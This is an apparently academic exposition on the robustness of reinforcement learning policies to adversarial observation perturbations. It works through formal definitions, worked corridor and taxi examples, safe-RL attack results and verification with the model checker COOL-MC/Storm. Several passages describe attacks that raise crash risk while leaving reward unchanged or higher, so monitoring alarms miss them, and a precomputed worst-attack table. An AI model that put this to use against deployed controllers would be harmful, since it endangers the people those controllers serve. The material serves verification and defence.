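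How often the intrinsic weakness matters is open to dispute. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues that the true state and the perturbed observation usually have the same optimal action, so the ordinary optimal policy is inherently robust, and it restricts the adversary to observations for which this holds. The argument is plausible for an Atari game in which each pixel may change by up to 1/255, because a change that small doesn't show the ball in a different position. It fails in the grid, where the false report accurately describes another cell.

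### A best policy need not exist

Every policy has a worst-case value, but there may be no policy whose worst-case value is the highest from every starting state. In the ring of three states, a policy that was best from every state would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay with certainty in both. It would also have to stay when it observes state 1, because otherwise the adversary could make it leave states 2 and 3 by reporting state 1. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from state 1, while tossing a coin earns 50 from there.

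The same example shows that randomness can help a policy, though it never helps the adversary. Each of the eight deterministic policies does worse than the coin-toss policy from at least one of the three states.

The asymmetry arises because the adversary knows the true state and can choose a perturbation separately for each one, while the policy receives only the observation. The policy must respond in the same way to a given observation whatever the true state, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. This difficulty does not arise when evaluating a fixed policy, because only the adversary makes choices.

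Memory helps a policy tell the states apart. When Zhang and colleagues held the grid adversary fixed and solved for the best response, they obtained a controller with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward. But the controller was optimized against only that adversary, and one designed against the controller might lower its reward more. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that even with unlimited memory, there may be no policy that is best from every state. If the distribution of starting states is given, an optimal policy with memory exists. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, with two starting screens chosen to be easy to confuse, they computed a value of 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both the agent and the adversary had memory, and 0.759 when neither did. In another small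 game, giving memory to both lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0.

### Holding the action, the reward or a property fixed

A guarantee over every allowed perturbation can apply to the policy's action at each state, its expected reward, or the probability that a property holds. These guarantees differ in strength.

The strongest definition of robustness requires that no allowed perturbation change the policy's action at any state it can reach. The induced Markov chain then stays the same, so the expected reward and the probability of every property do too. Nie and colleagues define the *robust radius* at a state as the distance to the nearest observation that changes the policy's decision. They show that if the radius is at least $\varepsilon$ everywhere, no $\varepsilon$-bounded attack lowers the expected reward. If the radius is exactly $\varepsilon$, the nearest such observation may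 itself be allowed, so it is safer to require a strictly larger radius. Checking the radius requires only the policy network and the states, not the transition probabilities.

A policy can change its actions under a perturbation without losing reward, since many changes of action are harmless. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment in which two actions are optimal in every state. A policy that uses one action in half the states and the other in the rest will change its behaviour under false observations, and a test based on actions would reject it even though it loses no reward.

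An attack can change a policy's expected reward without changing the probability of a given property, or the reverse. Suppose a delivery robot always earns a reward of 1 on the main road, while a shortcut gives a reward of 2 half the time and ends in a collision with no reward the other half. An attack that diverts the robot to the shortcut leaves its expected reward at 1 but raises the probability of a collision from 0 to 0.5. An attack may also make the taxi take a long detour with plenty of fuel, which lowers its reward but leaves $P(F(empty\wedge pass))$ at 0. Robustness for one property does not guarantee robustness for another either, since the robot may eventually stop with probability 1 on both routes even though the shortcut adds a risk of collision.

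A suitable reward function can make the expected reward equal the probability of an event. The policy earns 1 the first time the event occurs and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. Minimising the expected reward over attacks then gives the lowest probability an adversary can cause, and maximising it gives the highest. Both are needed because an attack can do harm by making survival less likely or collisions more likely. With discounting, the expected reward no longer equals the probability, because later events count for less. Gross and colleagues define $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robustness directly in terms of the probability, so it doesn't need this reward function.

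### What a small change in action can cost

Exact equality of actions is a lot to ask of a policy that returns a probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues offer a graded version, their Theorem 5, in which a small change in the distribution guarantees a small loss of value:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\underline V_\pi(s)\big]\ \le\ C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

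$$C=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The *total variation distance* $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ between two action distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If a policy brakes with probability 0.90 at the true observation and 0.85 at a false one, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.05.

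At $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting, $C$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. But the discounted reward always lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no attack can lower it by more than 200 times that amount. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation distance is below $200/19{,}802$, or about 0.01, at every state and for every allowed observation. In the braking example, the bound on the loss is 990, although the loss cannot exceed 200.

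The constant is also slightly too small. The proof relies on a theorem by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, whose leading term carries a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the later proof omits. Restoring it gives

$$C=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max},$$

which is 20,000 times the largest reward at $\gamma=0.99$. The bound then beats the trivial limit exactly when the distance is below $1-\gamma$.

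A simple case shows how tight the corrected bound is. A robot on a ledge earns 1 per step for the safe action. The other action drops it into a pit, where it earns −1 on that step and every step after. The policy always chooses the safe action at the true observation, but chooses the other action with probability $q$ at the worst allowed observation, so the total variation distance between the two action distributions is $q$.

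| $q$ | Actual loss of value | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 183.5 | 2,000 |

The bound is worthless for changes above 0.01, but it is nearly exact for very small ones, so nobody could improve the constant much without further assumptions about the environment. In the first row, the actual loss is 1.9804, just above the 1.9802 that the original constant allows.

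Few practical policies stay within that range. For a deterministic policy with discrete actions, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The bound is therefore vacuous if the action changes in even one state, and unnecessary if no action changes. For a robot whose actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to shifting the mean by about one fortieth of that standard deviation. Nie and colleagues restate the theorem using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the threshold is about 0.0002.

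The theorem is more useful as a reason for a training method. It links the loss of value to how much the policy's output varies over $B(s)$, which is why Zhang and colleagues penalised changes in action when they trained their more robust Walker2d policy. The penalty sums over the states the policy visits in training, whereas the theorem takes the maximum over all states, so a low penalty does not prove that the loss of value is small.

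### A limit per step or per episode

The worst-case operator assumes the perturbation limit applies to each step separately. If the adversary instead has a total budget for the episode, its options depend on how much it has already used. In the same state, it might show a false observation early in the episode but have to show the true one later, so the best attack is no longer a function of the state alone.

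The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. Suppose an adversary may perturb at most ten observations per episode. The program keeps a separate estimate for each combination of state and number of perturbations left, from 0 to 10. For each combination, it compares how badly the agent does after a true report, which leaves the count unchanged, and after each possible false report, which lowers it by one. The taxi's table grows from 8,576 entries to 94,336. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) obtains a similar result for an adversary who can alter the transition probabilities a limited number of times. The optimal policy there can depend on the number of deviations as well as the state, but it needs no other information about the past. A budget on the total *size* of the perturbations is harder to handle because the remaining amount can be any real number.

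Per-step and total-budget guarantees can be converted into each other, but the bound may change. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, a per-step guarantee at 0.5 also covers an adversary with a total budget of 0.5, who can never exceed 0.5 in a single step. Converting the other way requires a much larger bound over many steps. An adversary who uses 0.5 at each of 100 steps uses $0.5\times\sqrt{100}=5$ in total, so a total-budget guarantee must be at least 5 to cover it. Certificates based on adding random noise often use a total budget, so their $\varepsilon$ is not directly comparable with a per-step one.

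### Random noise in place of an adversary

Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace the adversary with a *noise kernel*, a fixed probability $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$ of observing $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. Noise turns the policy into a *disturbed policy*, which averages its responses:

$$\pi_\nu(a\mid s)=\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid\hat s).$$

With $J$ as the expected reward, a policy is *$\kappa$-robust* against $\nu$ if $J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\le\kappa$.

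This definition measures average loss, which can be far below the worst case. Suppose the laboratory value in the sepsis example reads 4 with probability 0.05, 5 with probability 0.90 and 6 with probability 0.05. The patient survives with probability $0.95\times0.86+0.05\times0.32=0.833$, so the policy loses 0.027 and is 0.03-robust against this noise. An adversary choosing among the same three readings would always show 4, and the policy would lose 0.54.

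Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the adversarial setting a special case of theirs, in which the kernel gives probability one to a single observation. That is correct for any particular attack, but the worst-case definition requires a policy to be $\kappa$-robust against *every* kernel that stays within $B(s)$. The noise definition suits a sensor whose errors engineers have measured and expect to stay the same. It offers little protection if the errors are unknown or someone chooses them.

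The paper also proves that any policy which ignores its observations is maximally robust, whatever the noise. A doctor's assistant that prescribes $a_1$ to every patient performs no worse under noise or attack, but 68% of its patients die. Worst-case definitions have the same problem whenever they compare a policy only with its own undisturbed performance. Jarne Ornia and colleagues address this by first training for undisturbed reward until it is within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable. They then search for the most robust policy within that tolerance.

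## Setting a limit on how much a property may change

An attack can make accidents more likely without lowering a policy's reward, so Gross and colleagues limit how much the probability of a specified event can change.

### Harm that reward does not register

In the published version of their paper, Gross and colleagues list the taxi's penalties, which are negative rewards. The penalty for an ordinary step is 21 plus the distance in grid cells to the taxi's next stop, which is the waiting passenger if the taxi is empty and the destination if someone is on board. There is no penalty for delivering the passenger, and the penalty for running out of fuel away from the gas station is 1,500.

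Suppose an attack makes the taxi drive around about three cells from its next stop. Each step then costs about 24, whether the passenger is waiting at the kerb or trapped in the taxi. After 63 steps the total is 1,512, more than the penalty for running dry. An attacker who only minimises reward has no reason to prefer one kind of aimless driving to the other, and a tester who only measures reward cannot tell them apart. A temporal property can. The formula

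$$fuel \ge 4\ U\ \big(G(jobs=1 \wedge \neg empty \wedge pass)\big)$$

describes a taxi that completes one job, picks up a second passenger and never lets that passenger out. Here $G\,a$ ("always") means that $a$ holds in every state from then on, and $\neg$ means "not".

The most direct evidence that reward can be misleading comes from *safe reinforcement learning*, where the environment returns a safety cost as well as a reward at each step. The goal of training is to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked such policies on six simulated robot tasks. In one, Car-Run, a car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries. It incurs one unit of cost for each step above the speed limit and one for each step outside the boundaries.

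Two of their attacks use critics. The maximum-cost attack searches for the observation that leads to the action with the highest predicted future cost. The maximum-reward attack does the same for predicted future reward, so it is meant to make the policy *more* successful at its task. The table gives averages for Car-Run at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, over five trained policies and 50 episodes each.

| Attack | Reward | Safety cost |
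|---|---|---|
| None | 560.9 | 0.16 |
| Minimum reward | 496.7 | 0.0 |
| Maximal action difference | 500.7 | 0.04 |
| Random noise | 552.5 | 16.7 |
| Maximum cost | 624.9 | 184.0 |
| Maximum reward | 625.1 | 184.1 |

The two attacks that lowered reward most made the car slightly safer, because a slow car stays under the speed limit. The two that did the most harm raised its reward by 11%. Ranking these attacks by how much they lowered reward would therefore put them in almost the reverse order of danger.

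The maximum-reward attack works because a policy that already earns the highest reward possible within the cost limit can earn more only by exceeding that limit. Liu and colleagues call such high-reward, rule-breaking behaviour "tempting". The argument assumes that the policy is exactly optimal and that the attack does raise its reward, and neither is certain in practice. On two of the six tasks, the attack lowered reward substantially, from 446.8 to 296.2 for a car driving in a circle and from 706.9 to 121.9 for a drone doing the same. Cost rose on both, but someone watching the reward would have noticed that something was wrong.

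Later experiments showed the same pattern. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained their own policies for Car-Run. A maximum-cost attack raised average reward from 813.6 to 881.6 and cost from 0 to 282. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a policy in the driving simulator MetaDrive. At the largest $\varepsilon$ they tried, the policy's reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, while the average number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode.

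Replacing reward with total cost does not entirely solve the problem. When Fan and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.20 for a circling drone, the share of steps that broke the safety rule rose from 9.2% to 26.4%. But the share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%, which left less time for cost to accumulate. In MetaDrive, collisions end the episode and add no cost, so a crash can lower the total. If collisions are the concern, it is safer to measure their probability directly.

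### The impact of one attack

The *property impact* of an attack $\delta$ is the absolute difference it makes to the probability of the property:

$$PI(\delta) = |P_\delta(\varphi) - P(\varphi)|.$$

To compute it, Gross and colleagues build the induced Markov chain twice, once without the attack and once with it, and compare the two probabilities. Their formal definition uses FGSM applied to one named feature, but they note that any other attack could be used instead. They also use the measure to design attacks, by computing the impact of each feature and perturbing the one with the largest impact.

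Without a model of the environment, a tester can estimate the impact by counting failures in runs with and without the attack. Fan and colleagues tested their attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs of up to 300 steps under attack, and in none of 20 runs without it. The attack's estimated impact on $P(F_{\le 300}\,\textit{off track})$ is therefore about 0.89. Random noise of the same size caused no exits in five runs, so its estimated impact was 0.

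We can infer little about the robot's robustness from that zero, because the first attack chose from the same perturbation set. Even an exactly computed impact of zero would be what Gross and colleagues call "a weak statement about robustness".

### Collecting every action an attack can cause

To cover all these attacks at once, Gross and colleagues list the actions that each state's perturbation set can produce. For a policy that returns a single action,

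$$\Omega(s) = \{\pi(\hat s) : \hat s \in B(s)\}.$$

They call $\Omega$ a *permissive policy*, a term that *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) defines more generally as any map from states to sets of actions. Here, each state's set contains exactly the actions an adversary could cause. If a taxi's sensor may read its fuel as 4, 5 or 6, and the policy drives north at 4 and 5 but refuels at 6, then $\Omega(s)$ contains "north" and "refuel". The paper's definition counts only actions available in the true state.

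Replacing observations with actions in the model doesn't limit what the adversary can do, because two false readings that lead to the same action have the same effect on the environment. The replacement can also make the model much smaller. If a perturbation set contains a thousand readings that lead to only two different actions, the adversary has just two choices.

Applying $\Omega$ to the environment gives a more compact version of the adversary's MDP, whose choices in state $s$ are the actions in $\Omega(s)$. A model checker can then find the highest and lowest probabilities, $P^{max}(\varphi)$ and $P^{min}(\varphi)$, of the property under any attack. The MDP must include every state reachable through any of these actions, because a false reading may lead the taxi into streets it never visits when its readings are correct.

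For robots with continuous actions, $\Omega(s)$ is usually infinite. Xu and colleagues define the same set for their simulated cars and approximate it using bounds on the neural network's output.

### The definition

A policy is $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robust for the property $\varphi$ if

$$|P^*(\varphi)-P(\varphi)| \le \alpha,$$

where $P^*$ is the maximum or minimum probability over all allowed perturbations. Gross and colleagues use $P^{max}$ if the adversary wants to make the event more likely and $P^{min}$ if it wants to make it less likely. Ruling out a large change in either direction requires both:

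$$\max\big(P^{max}(\varphi)-P(\varphi),\ P(\varphi)-P^{min}(\varphi)\big)\le\alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the largest property impact of any allowed attack, and also the smallest $\alpha$ for which the policy passes. Reporting this number is more informative than reporting only "robust" or "not robust", because readers can compare it with their own limit.

### A corridor with four positions

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 3. Position 0 is a hazard, position 3 is the goal, and the run ends when the robot reaches either. The robot starts at 2. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. The policy reads the position and returns "right" at readings 0, 1 and 2 and "left" at reading 3.

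Without an attack, the robot tries to go right from both 1 and 2. From position 2, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Otherwise it slips to position 1, and from there it either slips again into the hazard or returns to 2. One round from position 2 therefore has three possible outcomes:

- the goal, with probability 0.9;
- the hazard, with probability $0.1\times0.1=0.01$;
- back to position 2, with probability $0.1\times0.9=0.09$.

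A return to 2 starts an identical round, so the probability that the robot ever reaches the hazard is the hazard's share of the first two outcomes:

$$P(F\,hazard)=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.9}=0.011.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, a reading may be off by one. An attack that always lowers the reading by one gives the policy 1 at position 2 and 0 at position 1. The policy still returns "right" both times, so the Markov chain is unchanged and the property impact is 0.

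The full perturbation sets give a different answer:

| True position | Allowed readings | Actions returned | $\Omega(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | right, right, right | {right} |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | right, right, left | {right, left} |

The adversary has a choice only at position 2, where it can report 3 and make the robot try to go left. One round from position 2 then reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and the hazard with probability $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, and returns to 2 with probability 0.81. This gives

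$$P^{max}(F\,hazard)=\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.1}=0.474.$$

The increase is $0.474-0.011=0.463$. The lowest probability, $P^{min}$, is the undisturbed 0.011, because going right at position 2 is the safest choice. The largest impact is therefore 0.463, so the policy fails at $\alpha=0.05$ and passes at $\alpha=0.5$.

The policy responds wrongly to a reading of 3, which it never receives in an undisturbed run because the run is over once the true reading is 3. Training would therefore not correct the output "left" there. An attack that always *raised* the reading by one would have exposed the fault.

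### How the verdict depends on ε, α and the property

A larger $\varepsilon$ gives the adversary more readings to choose from, so the largest impact never decreases. At $\varepsilon=2$ the adversary can also report 3 from position 1, and so send the robot left from both positions. The probability of reaching the hazard rises to $0.81/0.91=0.890$, an increase of 0.879. Raising $\varepsilon$ further has no effect, since every reading from 0 to 3 is already available at both positions.

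| | Largest impact | $\alpha=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon<1$ | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| $1\le\varepsilon<2$ | 0.463 | fails | passes | passes |
| $\varepsilon\ge2$ | 0.879 | fails | fails | passes |

Because the readings are whole numbers, the impact jumps at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=2$ and is constant in between. Passing at $\varepsilon=0.9$ is therefore no evidence of passing at $\varepsilon=1$.

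Whether the policy passes also depends on the property's time limit. At $\varepsilon=1$, the impact on reaching the hazard is $0.09-0.01=0.08$ within two steps, 0.298 within ten steps, and 0.463 with no time limit. At $\alpha=0.1$, the policy therefore passes for the two-step property and fails for the other two. A short time limit makes a policy look more robust if the adversary needs time to cause harm.

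Whether a policy is robust also depends on which event the property measures. Suppose the robot never slips. At $\varepsilon=1$ the adversary can still send it left from position 2, but the policy always sends it right again from position 1. The robot then moves between the two positions forever. The probability of reaching the hazard stays at 0, so the policy is robust for that property even at $\alpha=0$, but the probability of reaching the goal falls from 1 to 0.

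### Choosing α

No single value of $\alpha$ suits every property. An impact cannot exceed the larger of $P(\varphi)$ and $1-P(\varphi)$, so if an event has probability 0.5 without disturbance, every policy passes at $\alpha=0.5$. Below that value, the choice depends on which changes count as harmful and how serious they are.

Only an increase in the probability of a collision matters, but a two-sided limit can reject a policy because an attack might reduce that probability. Suppose the corridor policy is reversed, so that it goes left at readings 0, 1 and 2 and right at 3. Undisturbed, it reaches the hazard with probability 0.890. At $\varepsilon=1$ an adversary can report 3 at position 2 and reduce this to 0.091. The policy fails a two-sided limit of 0.5 because of this reduction, although it passes a one-sided limit on increases even at $\alpha=0$. The one-sided limit is better suited to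 collisions, but it accepts even a very unsafe policy if no perturbation can make it worse.

People monitoring a system in use face a similar choice between a one-sided and a two-sided limit. Liu and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward, even if it raises it a lot, because, they argue, engineers usually set an alarm for performance that is too low. A self-driving car that arrives very late looks faulty, but it is hard to say how early would be suspicious. In their Car-Run results, however, the cars that broke the speed limit received 11% more reward than usual, which is a reason to consider an upper alarm too. A two-sided limit makes sense if any unexplained change in behaviour deserves investigation.

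The limit can also be absolute or relative. At $\varepsilon=1$, the corridor attack multiplies the probability of reaching the hazard by 43 and lowers the probability of reaching the goal by 47%, from 0.989 to 0.526. The robot always ends at one or the other, so both probabilities change by 0.463. Whether the tester measures failure or success can therefore affect the result under a relative limit, but not under an absolute one. If the undisturbed probability is 0, as it is for every taxi property that Gross and colleagues list, any increase would exceed a relative limit.

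Absolute limits also have a serious weakness when the event is rare and catastrophic. Suppose a vehicle crashes once in a million trips. At $\alpha=0.05$, it would pass even if an attack raised the probability of a crash to one in twenty. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day under that attack would have about 50 crashes a day, compared with about one every three years without it. For such events, $\alpha$ should be no larger than the additional risk the operator would accept on a single trip, which may be one in a million or less.

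*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* instead bounds the expected *utility* of the total reward. Utility can give very bad episodes more weight than an ordinary average does, so good episodes are less likely to hide a disaster. Policies trained to be risk-averse generally obtained better guarantees than risk-neutral ones, especially against large perturbations, but too much risk aversion made them overly cautious and weakened the guarantees. The bound still depends on reward, so it can account for a crash only if the reward function penalises it.

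### A policy that always crashes

The main objection to $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robustness is that a policy that always crashes is perfectly robust, because its crash probability is 1 with or without an attack. Any policy that ignores its observations also passes at every $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. One such policy always goes left in a corridor and reaches the hazard in 89% of runs.

The objection is correct, and it shows that robustness and safety are different properties. The usual remedy is to add an absolute limit $\beta$ on the worst-case probability itself:

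$$P^{max}(F\,hazard)\le\beta.$$

The table compares three corridor policies at $\varepsilon=1$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.05.

| Policy | $P$ | $P^{max}$ | Change at most 0.05? | $P^{max}$ at most 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (left only at reading 3) | 0.011 | 0.474 | no | no |
| Always left | 0.890 | 0.890 | yes | no |
| Always right | 0.011 | 0.011 | yes | yes |

An absolute limit also helps in choosing $\alpha$. If the undisturbed probability is 0.011 and the operator will accept at most 0.05 under attack, the allowed increase is 0.039. No value of $\alpha$ would be small enough for the policy that always goes left, because its probability exceeds the limit even without an attack.

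If the operator cares only about the hazard, the absolute limit is enough to judge the policy, and $\alpha$ is unnecessary. The size of the change still helps find the cause of a failure. If the probability is already high without disturbance and changes little, that suggests a bad policy or a dangerous environment. A large change from a low undisturbed probability suggests that the policy relies too heavily on accurate observations, as the original corridor policy does.

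Ordinary safe training may leave no room for any increase in cost. Liu and colleagues prove that an optimal policy uses its whole cost limit whenever breaking the limit would earn more reward. Suppose the limit is 5, one policy has an expected cost of 2, and a more rewarding policy has an expected cost of 182. Choosing the second policy with probability 1/60 at the start of each episode, and the first otherwise, gives an expected cost of exactly 5 and a higher reward than the first policy alone, so the first policy was not optimal. The proof depends on allowing such mixtures, and the policies in the experiments had costs well below their limit of 5 on most tasks. Still, training that rewards a policy for using its whole limit works against keeping a safety margin.

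Several methods therefore apply the limit to the worst case during training. Liu and colleagues observe that a policy that stays within its cost limit under the attack that maximises cost will do so under every allowed attack. This is true of the exact maximum, but they train against an approximation found with a critic and gradient steps. A drone policy trained this way had a cost of 3.0 under the maximum-cost attack and 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack, above the limit of 5. Xu and colleagues also limit the worst-case cost but estimate it with a neural network, so their method can encourage safety under attack but not guarantee it.

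A policy that does nothing can satisfy even a sound absolute limit on accidents. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one drone policy trained with a penalty for changing its action under attack had zero safety cost under every attack they tried, but its reward was 0.3, compared with 346.1 for an ordinary policy. A useful requirement therefore also needs the lowest probability of success, $P^{min}(F\,goal)$, to stay above some value that makes the system worth using.

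## Checking the limit with a probabilistic model checker

To decide whether a policy is $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robust, a tester must compute $P^{max}(\varphi)$ or $P^{min}(\varphi)$ over all allowed attacks. Gross and colleagues do this with an extension of COOL-MC, a program that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm.

### Building the model under attack

Without an adversary, COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time. It starts at the initial state, runs the policy there and adds every state that the returned action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Gross's pseudocode for the sepsis benchmark also skips states that no longer matter for the property. For example, if a taxi has already run out of fuel with a passenger on board, nothing it does later can change the answer.

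The robustness check adds a loop over the allowed observations:

1. Start at the initial state.
2. List every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the true state, including the true one.
3. Run the policy on each reading and keep every different action it returns.
4. For each of these actions, add the states it can lead to from the true state, with their probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at every new state.
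6. Give the finished Markov decision process to Storm, which computes $P^{max}(\varphi)$ or $P^{min}(\varphi)$.
7. Subtract the undisturbed $P(\varphi)$ and compare the size of the difference with $\alpha$.

The check uses only the policy's outputs, so vanishing or erratic gradients can't make it miss a harmful reading, and a larger network only makes each query slower.

Gross and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five states, numbered 0 to 4, and readings that may be off by one. When the readings are correct, the policy never reaches state 2. Storm finds that an adversary can make it reach state 2 with probability 1, so the policy fails at every $\alpha$ below 1. The adversary needs only a single false reading of 2 when the true state is 1.

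Storm can also return the action that achieves the maximum in each state. The tester looks up a reading that made the policy return that action in step 3. These readings form a table of the worst attack for every state, which anyone can replay against the policy. An attacker who has the model and the policy can prepare the same table in advance and use it while the system is running.

In step 3, a false reading can lead the policy to choose an action that is impossible in the true state. The 2022 definition leaves such actions out, but a real system has to do something when it receives one. In Gross (2026), *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-Bridge Network Maintenance*, a policy schedules repairs for three bridges on a shared budget. If it orders repairs that the remaining budget can't cover, the simulator substitutes the first available action in lexicographic order,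 which is to do nothing on all three bridges. The undisturbed policy never chooses this action, but an adversary who overstates the budget might trigger it. The model should therefore include the substitute action, because a check that left out impossible actions would miss this attack.

Storm's answers also have a small numerical error, with a default precision of $10^{-6}$. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1 for their orchard game, Storm computed the highest winning probability as 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. An underestimate is dangerous in a robustness check because a policy may pass if the computed $P^{max}$ is too low.

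### Adversaries with memory

The attacks that Gross and colleagues define depend only on the current state. Storm's maximum, as Volk and colleagues explain, ranges over all rules for making the choices, including rules that use the entire history of the run.

This makes no difference to the result for "eventually" and "until" properties like $F(empty \wedge pass)$, because some worst-case adversary needs neither memory nor randomness, as with discounted reward. The chance that a taxi later strands a passenger depends on its current state and what the adversary does from then on, not on how it got there.

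A time limit changes this. Suppose a vehicle reaches a junction after either 98 or 99 steps, each with probability 0.5, and the property to check is whether it collides within 100 steps. One false reading sends it through a narrow gap, where it collides on the next step with probability 0.5. Another sends it on a detour, where it collides on the second step with probability 0.9.

| Attack | Arrives after 98 steps | Arrives after 99 steps | Overall |
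|---|---|---|---|
| Always the gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Always the detour | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Detour after 98, gap after 99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The best attack depends on the step number as well as the state. Storm includes such attacks and returns 0.70, whereas no attack that depends on the state alone exceeds 0.50. If the vehicle never collides when undisturbed and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the check rejects a policy that would pass if only attacks that depend on the state alone were counted. The stricter check is more useful because a real attacker can count steps.

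The adversary also needs memory for some properties without a time limit. One taxi property requires fuel to stay at 4 or more until an endless trip with the second passenger starts. If fuel has never dropped below 4, the trip can still start later. Once fuel has dropped below 4, the property can hold only if the trip had already started and is never interrupted. The best false reading at the same junction can depend on whether fuel has ever dropped below 4, so the adversary has to remember this.

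The policy must have no memory of its own, because COOL-MC runs it on the current observation alone. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, which increases the number of states.

### What the enumeration costs

For one integer feature, there are at most $2\varepsilon+1$ readings to try at each state. If all $n$ features can be wrong at once, there are up to $(2\varepsilon+1)^n$. The taxi's state has ten features:

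| | One feature wrong | All ten features wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 3 | 59,049 |
| $\varepsilon=2$ | 5 | 9,765,625 |

With a taxi model of 8,576 states, checking all ten features at $\varepsilon=1$ could require running the policy 506 million times. Excluding readings outside a feature's range, such as 11 units of fuel in a ten-unit tank, would lower this number. Whether to exclude them depends on the threat. A working fuel gauge may never show 11, but someone who tampers with the data can send any number. If features are real numbers, the method can't list every possible reading because there are infinitely many.

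The check also has to explore states that the policy visits only under attack. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives an idea of how many there can be, although it involves no adversary. In a task with moving obstacles, the model had 625 states when it included only the policy's most likely action and 15,625 when it included every action with positive probability. The time rose from 1.5 seconds to 1,325 seconds. Building and checking the whole environment without the policy, with the same 15,625 states, took 2.0 seconds, so nearly all of the 1,325 seconds went into building the model with the policy in the loop rather than computing the probability.

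A policy may behave very badly in the additional states. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes small policy networks whose weights were written directly by large language models. Two of the taxi policies chose an optimal action in only 39% of the model's states. Both still completed their two jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. A false reading could send such a taxi into one of those states, or make it act as if it were in one.

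### Policies that choose at random

The procedure above assumes that the policy returns one action for each reading. If the policy instead returns a probability distribution over actions, keeping every possible action gives the adversary too much power.

Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.99 and accelerates with probability 0.01 at every allowed reading. The adversary can't change these probabilities, so its impact is zero. But if the model contains "brake" and "accelerate" as separate choices, the adversary in the model can choose "accelerate" every time. Many networks give every action a positive probability. For such a network, the adversary in the model can choose any action at every step, so the result no longer depends on the policy.

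*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* shows how large this error can be. For three trained policies, it compares the correct probability with the results of two shortcuts. One always takes the most likely action, and the other allows a free choice of action in every state.

| Task and event | Most likely action only | Policy's own probabilities | Free choice of action |
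|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Moving obstacles: collision in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first two tasks, free choice overstates the probability. In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, taking only the most likely action misses a collision that the real policy is certain to have.

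Free choice still gives a sound robustness check. The more powerful adversary in the model can produce any mixture of actions that the real adversary can, so the computed worst case is always at least as bad as the true one. However, the check may reject policies that are robust.

For a stochastic policy, an exact check gives the adversary one choice per *reading*. Each choice averages the transition probabilities of the policy's actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action given that reading. An action that is taken with probability 0.3 and leads to a state with probability 0.2 adds 0.06 to the probability of reaching that state. Two readings can share a choice only if they give the same transition probabilities, so the model usually can't shrink as much as it does for a deterministic policy.

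### Exact impacts beside two attacks

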